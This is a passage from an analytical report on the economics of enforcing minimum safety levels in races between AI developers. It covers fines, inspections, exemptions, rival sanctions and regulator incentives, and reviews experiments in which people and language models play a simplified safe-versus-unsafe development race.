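The gain levels off as teams are added and never exceeds 0.0625 in this example. The necessary fine keeps rising because each team's chance of being inspected keeps falling. Going from five teams to ten multiplies the gain by 1.8 and the necessary fine by 3.6. With a perfectly enforced floor of 0.5, disaster risk is the same for any number of teams from two up, but the number of teams still determines how much enforcement the floor needs.

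With 20 teams, the fine is larger than the whole prize, and a team that lost the race might be unable to pay it. The regulator could disqualify cheaters instead. To deter cheating, it would then need to inspect each team with a probability of 18% if there are five teams (about one inspection per race), 44% if there are ten (between four and five inspections) and 67% if there are 20 (more than 13).

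When enforcement is weak, some teams may cheat while others comply. With ten teams, a team gains 0.040 by cheating if it expects all the others to comply, but about 0.01 if it expects them all to cheat. An expected penalty of 0.02 falls between these gains, so neither universal compliance nor universal cheating is an equilibrium.

A higher floor is harder to enforce. With five teams, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the gain from cheating more than five times as large. Lower enmity makes a floor easier to enforce. With ten teams and a floor of 0.5, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain from 0.040 to less than 0.006. By lowering enmity, a windfall clause could therefore make enforcement much easier, even in races where the clause would add little to safety once the floor was in force.

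### Cheating when capabilities are public

Public information makes cheating far more tempting. In a close race, the leader chooses a safety level of f + Δ, where Δ is its lead, so its score equals the runner-up's. A runner-up that secretly goes even slightly below f is then certain to win. At full enmity, its payoff rises from zero to almost f. In the example, that is a gain of nearly 0.5, compared with 0.0225 for five teams without information.

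Weaker teams may also be tempted to cheat. A team that is 0.2 less capable than the runner-up can win by cutting safety by slightly more than 0.2, which leaves it with a payoff of about 0.3. If the teams' capabilities are evenly spaced, three teams in a field of five could gain by cheating, and six in a field of ten. The runner-up's violation would also be hard to catch because it can be tiny. A leader that doubted the inspectors would keep its own safety below f + Δ as a precaution. The safety floor's large benefit under public information therefore depends on unusually good enforcement.

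### Spreading inspections over more developers

Repeated inspections improve the odds of catching a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks m of a firm's K controls each year and recognizes a deficient control with probability d. The chance of catching a given deficiency within t years is

1 − (1 − dm/K)ᵗ.

With 20 controls, eight checks a year and d = 0.8, this is 32% in one year and 69% over three.

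The same formula applies to inspections spread across developers, with n in place of K. If the number of developers doubles from 20 to 40 and the regulator still makes eight inspections a year, the chance of catching a given violator falls to 16% in one year and 41% over three. The race may also end before the regulator catches the violator. In the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, an annual inspection might take place only once.

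*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends improving detection, or aiming checks where problems are likely, over hiring more auditors. That makes sense for a fixed number of firms, but raising d from 0.8 to its maximum of 1 would make up for only five more developers in a field of 20. If more than five join, the regulator needs more inspections or better targeting.

Developers may also take a lack of audits as a sign that the inspector can't carry them out. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models one firm that learns about an inspector's capacity from whether audits happen. Suppose, as an invented example, that a functioning inspector audits with 60% probability in each period, an overstretched one with 10%, and the firm at first considers the two equally likely. After one period without an audit, the firm puts the chance that the inspector is overstretched at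 69%, and after three at 92%. The model has only one firm, so it doesn't examine the effect of adding developers. But if an agency spreads the same number of audits over more developers, each will go longer between audits and may reasonably conclude that the rule is no longer enforced.

### A developer that the rule does not reach

A floor may not apply to every developer. For example, a developer may be in another country or below the size at which the rule takes effect. In the no-information case, a single exempt team's best choice is the same as a secret cheater's, and the other teams still do best at the floor.

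With e = 1, μ = 1 and f = 0.5, an exempt team among five chooses a safety level of 0.35 and wins 35% of races instead of 20%. Disaster risk rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. Among ten teams, the exempt team chooses 0.30, wins 30% of races instead of 10%, and raises the risk to 0.56. In general it adds about

(e²f² − μ²/n²)/(4μ)

to the risk. In this example that is never more than 0.0625, however many teams there are.

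One exempt team therefore adds limited risk here. With no floor, the risk with ten teams would be 90%, so a floor that covers nine of them achieves 85% of the reduction that full coverage would. The exempt team restrains itself because it also loses if its AI causes a disaster. When several teams are exempt, they also put pressure on one another, as the next table shows for a race of five.

| Exempt teams out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
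|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level of exempt teams | – | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Disaster risk | 50% | 55% | 62% | 68% | 75% | 80% |

Risk rises almost in proportion to the number of exempt teams, so partial coverage does not suddenly fail at some threshold. But exemptions may make coverage less stable politically. With one of five teams exempt, each complying team's payoff falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while the exempt team gets 0.12, which gives the others a reason to seek exemptions too.

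The result also depends on assuming that only the winner's safety matters. If every developer can cause a separate catastrophe, an exempt developer is dangerous even when it loses, and a stricter floor for everyone else may not offset that danger.

### Competitors that punish or reward each other

Most published models of enforcement examine who would punish unsafe developers and why, rather than how enforcement changes with n. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* models punishment by competitors. It extends the evolutionary race between SAFE and UNSAFE development, in which developers always interact two at a time.

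A sanctioning developer always plays SAFE. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, it slows the rival down but also loses some speed itself. It might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share knowledge. A rewarding developer instead speeds up a safe rival, for example by lending staff, but also loses some speed itself.

With a speed advantage v of 1.5 and no sanctions, safe development spreads when the setback risk pᵣ is above 0.78. If a sanction reduces both developers' speeds by 1, the unsafe one slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the sanctioner stops. The model's payoffs then imply that sanctioners can replace unsafe developers when the risk is above about 0.60. If the sanction stops both developers, sanctioners can replace unsafe ones when the risk is above 0.33, which covers the whole range in which developers would earn more if all were safe.

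Sanctioning can reduce unsafe development even when it hurts the sanctioner as much as the offender, but it doesn't eliminate it. Once every developer is safe, those that never sanction earn as much as those that would, so the number of non-sanctioners can drift upward until unsafe developers can return. In the low-risk innovation zone, sanctions that hurt offenders a lot and sanctioners little also suppress risk-taking that would have raised developers' average payoff.

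Rewards have no such side effect, but they work only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver. A reward that adds 3 to a rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. Developers who give rewards remain rare because those who receive rewards without giving any do better. They still help because they can displace unsafe developers, and ordinary safe developers then displace them. The paper recommends rewards when a technology's risk is uncertain and sanctions when it is clearly high.

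Both methods would probably be harder to sustain with more than two developers. In a two-way race, a sanction that slows both developers by the same amount leaves the gap between their speeds unchanged. A third developer would pull ahead of both. It would also benefit from the sanction without being slowed by it, so each developer would prefer that another impose it.

This is a problem for any plan that relies on rivals to enforce safety. When six companies signed the White House accord, President Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In the model, policing works because each sanction slows the offender. The accord has no comparable penalty, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

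### Commitments that developers may decline

In their 2021 commitment model, Han and colleagues let two developers agree before the race to play SAFE in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a developer accepts and then plays UNSAFE, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, but a developer that openly refuses faces no penalty.

A careful developer also protects itself by playing UNSAFE whenever its rival refuses to commit, so refusing no longer gives the rival an easy win against a safe developer. The rival must now choose between a race in which both are safe and one in which both are unsafe. In a short race, the rival therefore does better by committing when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/v, the threshold above which developers earn more if all are safe.

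In the simulations, developers that openly refused to commit and took risks were most common when the setback risk was low. At intermediate risk, developers that committed and punished violators were most common. At high risk, most developers acted safely without any commitment. When punishment was less efficient, some developers committed and then cheated, so the agreements still needed credible penalties. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

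Han and colleagues studied only two developers at a time and left agreements among more developers to future work, although they expected the same qualitative results. The payoffs partly support that expectation, because this threshold is the same for any number of developers.

Unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently accepts with a probability of 90%, all of them accept 81% of the time with two developers, 59% with five and 35% with ten. In this model, a single refusal releases everyone else, as with the windfall clause. If the agreement still bound the others, the developer that refused would have the advantage of an exempt team. A floor doesn't need unanimous consent, but it does need a government with authority over all the developers.

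### Paying regulators to do their job

Regulators also have costs, and they may save money by not monitoring developers. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with populations of users, developers and regulators. In each game, one user decides whether to adopt an AI system, one developer decides whether to pay for safety, and one regulator decides whether to pay for monitoring. All three populations copy strategies that bring higher payoffs.

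In the basic version, the regulator receives funding whenever users adopt the system, whether or not it enforces the rules. Because enforcement only costs the regulator money, regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Larger penalties for developers make no difference because nobody imposes them.

Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch can produce a cycle. Regulators start enforcing, developers become safe, and regulators stop because there is nobody left to catch. Unsafe development then returns. Alalawi and colleagues often set the cost of a developer's precautions at 0.5 and the penalty at 1.5. With these values, if all users adopt the system, developers comply only while more than a third of regulators are enforcing.

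A better result is possible if users can see how well a regulator performs and reject AI systems overseen by a bad one. A regulator that neglects its work then loses its funding. In the simulations, this led to safe development when enforcement cost 0.5 and the regulator's funding was 4. When enforcement cost 5, it wasn't worthwhile for regulators, even when users monitored their performance.

Alalawi and colleagues didn't vary the number of competing developers, and they acknowledged that their model does not fully capture race dynamics. A rough extension of the model suggests why the number would matter. If one regulator had a fixed budget of 4 and had to spend 0.5 on each developer, it could check only eight. Funding that grew with the number of developers would remove this limit, and so would tests that several regulators could share.

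User pressure is also a weaker safeguard in a race to AGI than in an ordinary market, because users cannot protect themselves from a catastrophe by refusing to use the system that causes it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who repeatedly decide whether to pay to check a developer's product, and it represents regulation only as the strength of the punishment. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. Both models leave out changes in the number of racing developers.

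### Bounties and payments for vigilance

Governments could also leave inspections to private regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study a market for such regulators in *Both eyes open*, using the same two-developer race and fixed populations of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can pay 1 to become high-quality, which gives it a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator detects nothing. Companies see their regulator's quality before deciding how to behave. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to below the speed of a safe one.

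A bounty pays a regulator 1.2 for catching unsafe behavior. If companies behave safely whenever the regulator is good, a good regulator never earns the bounty and has a payoff of −1, while a poor regulator's payoff is 0. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies in the dilemma zone continue to behave unsafely.

Bova and colleagues call the alternative a vigilant incentive. It pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behavior. A high-quality regulator whose companies behave safely now earns 0.2, and a low-quality regulator whose companies behave unsafely earns nothing. In the simulations, this payment made high-quality regulation common in the dilemma zone and reduced unsafe development, although some low-quality regulators remained.

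More competitors could weaken this incentive. If both companies are always unsafe, a high-quality regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both, and the chance of that is 0.6², or 36%. With five companies the chance would fall to 8%, and with ten to less than 1%. A high-quality regulator would then almost certainly lose its payment, so it might never enter the industry. Paying the regulator separately for each company would avoid this.

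The scheme also requires the government to discover what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a separate institution to monitor AI companies. Evidence of ordinary harms usually appears later, but in a catastrophe the discovery may come too late to correct anyone's incentives.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors hired by the companies they audit may worry about losing the client if they are too strict. Requiring auditors to repay their fee after missing a violation would give them a reason to look harder, but someone would still have to check the auditors.

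### Why a larger fine may bring fewer audits

The fines in the cheating example deter everyone because the regulator commits in advance to a certain number of inspections. An inspector that decides each time whether to inspect may stop once everyone complies. Game theorists call models of this problem inspection games. In these games, a larger penalty lowers the equilibrium audit rate but leaves the compliance rate unchanged, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the "paradox of penalties".

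Suppose a developer gains 0.0225 by cheating, as in the five-team race, and is fined 0.10 if an audit catches it. It is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of an audit is 22.5%. Suppose also that an audit costs the inspector 1 and catching a cheater is worth 10 to it. The inspector is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 10% of developers cheat. In equilibrium, the audit rate is 22.5% and the cheating rate is 10%. Doubling the fine halves the audit rate to about 11%, but the cheating rate stays at 10% because it depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits.

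If the gain from cheating rises to 0.040, as it does with ten teams, the audit rate rises to 40% and the cheating rate stays at 10%. Audits per race rise from about one to four. This calculation ignores how rivals' cheating affects each developer's gain, but it suggests that more competitors may raise enforcement costs without raising the cheating rate. To reduce cheating, the government would have to make audits cheaper, reward detection more, or bind the inspector to an audit rate.

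According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, laboratory experiments found that higher punishment reduces inspection, as predicted, but that offenders also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Fines may therefore still help, within limits. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor and an AI operator that must remove the influence of deleted data from its model. Higher fines improved compliance, but beyond a certain level further increases had little effect. That game has one operator, and the game behind the paradox has one solver and one auditor, so neither covers what happens as competitors join.

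### If inspectors see only part of safety

A serious objection to all these calculations is that a regulator may not be able to observe a developer's "safety level". An inspector might be able to verify that the developer ran a set of tests, but not whether its staff took the results seriously.

Suppose a developer's safety level is the average of a visible half and a hidden half, and both slow it down equally. The law requires a level of 0.5 in the visible half. Because the developer can reduce the hidden half to zero, its overall safety can fall to 0.25. With no information, e = 1 and μ = 1, disaster risk is:

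| Disaster risk | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Floor of 0.5 on the visible half | 50% | 67% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Floor of 0.5 on all of safety | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the partial floor, risk still stops depending on the number of teams, but only once there are at least four, and at a much higher level. Perfect enforcement would not change this, because every developer is already obeying the law. The regulator could restore the 50% cap by requiring total safety in the visible half. But if the AI is safe only when both halves work, no requirement on the visible half can guarantee any overall level of safety, because a developer can still neglect the hidden half.

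Speed may also be the part that inspectors leave out, as with the accord's audits in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Yet a lab's research computing power may be easier to observe than the quality of its safety program. Alalawi and colleagues note that large computing facilities are much easier for governments to track than software, data or a model's internal parameters. A regulator that could not measure safety well might therefore do better to limit the size or pace of training runs, even though such a limit controls danger only indirectly.

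## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

Developers in the race models calculate or imitate according to a fixed rule, but real players may do neither. In two experiments from 2026, people and language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) played a simplified race with no minimum safety level.

### Pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han adapted the evolutionary race described earlier. They paired people online, with each person representing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, for example, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1.

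The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no clear difference. After the first round, players at both levels chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

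The evolutionary model fits these results poorly at standard settings, where it predicts that Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% between those two risk levels. Domingos and Han could bring it close to the human data only by assuming that players are only weakly inclined to copy more successful players and often choose at random.

One possible reason is that a player needs only a tiny lead to win. In a nine-round game against a rival that always plays Safe, a player can win the prize with a single Unsafe choice. When the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries a setback risk of only 10%, and the expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for never playing Unsafe. When the maximum is 60%, the expected payoff from one Unsafe choice is about 103 points. The maximum risk therefore hardly changes the temptation to be slightly less safe than a rival, the same temptation that led Alpha and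 Beta to undercut each other in the first example.

The 10% group did play Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the others behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant in a version that left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The rival's last move was a much better predictor,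 since a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

Players may also choose Unsafe because they expect to lose. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payments for Unsafe without risk. A version of the experiment in which losers could also suffer setbacks would help separate this explanation from fear of falling behind.

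### Language models with up to five competitors

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by Pham and colleagues, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player game, with 60 player records for each model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the 56% for people.

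Play differed despite the similar averages. A clustering program found eleven common patterns in the games. All eleven occurred among the human players, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races in larger groups, with three, four or five copies of the same model competing, but they used only two of the models, both small.

| Share of Unsafe choices | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
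|---|---|---|
| 3 players | 16% | 84% |
| 4 players | 27% | 87% |
| 5 players | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. But each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, so the differences between group sizes could be partly due to chance.

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 55% of the time in two-player races, and almost 30 percentage points more often with three players. For GPT-5-nano, the rate rose only from 14% to 16%. Pham and colleagues don't attribute any of these differences to group size alone, because the two-player races were not a matched comparison, and the number of players also changes the payoffs and the length of the prompts. The players share a market of fixed size, so if everyone plays Safe, each earns 1 point per round with two players and 0.33 with three, and loses 0.20 with five.

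Even a reliable average rate of Unsafe choices would not show how disaster risk changes with the number of players. Suppose half of all players always choose Unsafe and half always choose Safe, however many rivals they have. The average stays at 50%, but an unsafe player wins unless everyone in the race is safe. The chance of an unsafe winner is therefore 75% with two players and 97% with five.

These experiments neither confirm nor refute the prediction that more competitors lead to less safety, because the human experiment used only two-player races and the results for larger groups of language models are exploratory.

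### Could the models follow the game?

A language model can give a valid answer in every round without tracking who is ahead. To check for this, Pham and colleagues collected 685 answers to questions about the game from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of the questions about the rules correctly and every question about the payoff from a single round. But it was right only 37% of the time when working out the current state of the race, 22% when updating that state after a move, and 17% when calculating an expected payoff.

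A model that makes such mistakes may appear to respond to falling behind when it can't identify its position, so researchers should run this test before interpreting a model's choices as strategy. The scores are weak evidence about stronger models such as Claude Opus 5, which did not take the test.

The wording of the game also affected play. Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the Qwen model different stories about the same game. Six of the stories changed the model's choices compared with a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe.

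Instructions about personality had a much larger effect than group size. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The largest difference between group sizes in the table above is 11 points. Researchers studying the number of competitors could therefore easily mistake the effect of a change in the prompt for the effect of group size.

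### Contests with more people

Older experiments on risk-taking provide some evidence about larger groups of people. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave students 100 units each and let them bet any part on a lottery with an 80% chance of losing. Whoever had the most units afterwards won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing, whether there were two contestants or four.

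The average bet was 18 units with two contestants and 37 with four. The difference was not significant in the first of the 15 rounds but became clear as pairs learned to stop betting. By the last round, 75% of the students in pairs bet nothing, compared with 28% in groups of four.

This supports the idea that people take more risks against more rivals, even when the risks don't help them win. But nobody in these contests could harm anyone else, and the prize did not depend on being safe. When Eriksen and Kvaløy also told groups of four how many units each winner had finished with, the average bet rose to about 50. Publishing results may therefore lead people to copy successful gambles, which differs from the effect of letting rivals see one another's restraint.

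The effect of more rivals may also depend on how strongly a contest rewards small differences in performance. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests with two and eight players. People were especially likely to take more risk when the contest had more players and also rewarded small differences more strongly. In the theory by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk is also higher when small leads matter more.

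### Experiments with rules

No published race experiment seems to impose a minimum safety level. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated a market in which language models ran six AI companies and a regulator. The companies divided their budgets among research, safety and product work, and the regulator could take increasingly strong action against them. But the regulator set no minimum safety level, and the number of companies never changed. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played a developer, a regulator and a user, so there was no race between developers.

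The effect of a minimum has been easier to study in experiments on voluntary giving. In *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016) divided students in Beijing into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into a common pool paid 0.6 tokens to every member of the group. Giving therefore increased the group's total earnings, but each student earned most by giving nothing.

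A required minimum of two tokens left the average contribution almost unchanged, at 7.7 tokens instead of 7.6. Students who gave more than two without the rule reduced their average contribution from 10.8 to 9.1 under it, which offset the increase from those who had given less. A minimum of seven raised the average from 8.4 to 10.9, and students who already gave more than seven hardly changed their contributions. Some of the individual changes may be due to chance, since people who give an unusually large amount once often give less the next time, but this doesn't explain why the two minimums affected the average so differently.

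If developers respond similarly, a low floor could lead the careful ones to do less. The race model in which teams know only their own capability predicts instead that teams above the floor become more careful, because the floor slows their weaker rivals. Kocher and colleagues did not study a race, so their result doesn't show which prediction is right, but it is a good reason to test several floors and record how teams above each one behave.

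### A test that varies both the number of players and the floor

Adding a minimum safety level to the game by Domingos and Han would reveal little, because removing the Unsafe option would remove all risk for any number of players. A better test would use the rules of the 2013 model, which allow any safety level. Each player would receive a random capability between 0 and 100 and choose a safety level between 0% and 100%. If the winner's AI was safe, the winner would get 100 points and each loser 50. Otherwise, everyone would get nothing. These points would stay the same for every group size, unlike in the game by Pham and colleagues.

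Researchers could then compare groups of two, three, five and eight, with no floor and with a floor of 60% that the computer enforced. In half of the groups, players would choose before learning any capabilities. In the other half, they would first see everyone's. The formulas from the earlier sections predict the following disaster risks:

| Predicted disaster risk | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 8 players |
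|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden, no floor | 0% | 33% | 60% | 75% |
| Capabilities hidden, floor of 60% | 0% | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| Capabilities public, no floor | 42% | 53% | 67% | 78% |
| Capabilities public, floor of 60% | 14% | 18% | 24% | 29% |

The test would show whether the minimum safety level caps the risk when capabilities are hidden, and whether it lowers the risk for every group size when capabilities are public.

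An additional floor of 30% would test for the effect Kocher and colleagues found. With hidden capabilities, the theory predicts that this floor changes nothing for groups of up to six. If players in these groups chose lower safety levels when the floor was present, the floor itself would be making them less careful, which the race models do not allow for.

The main measurement should be the winner's safety level, because the average level can hide the fact that winners are becoming more reckless. People should also play several races, since the difference between pairs and larger groups in Eriksen and Kvaløy's contests took time to appear.

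With 50 groups in each of the table's 16 conditions, the test would need 3,600 people. When capabilities are hidden, going from three players to eight should lower the winner's safety by 42 percentage points without the floor and by 7 with it, a difference of 35 points. If winners' safety levels had a standard deviation of 30 points within each condition, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 24 points. Domingos and Han paid each participant at most £7, so paying participants at that rate would cost at most about £25,000.

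Larger groups would be harder to run online because players drop out. In the experiment by Domingos and Han, about 1.4% of the players who started a race left before it ended. At that rate, about 11% of groups of eight would lose at least one player, compared with 3% of pairs.

A further version could let players choose extra speed that the floor did not cover and that raised the chance of disaster. Comparing how much they chose with and without the floor would measure offsetting directly. Language models could try out the design cheaply before people played it, as long as the models first passed the tests of whether they could follow the race.
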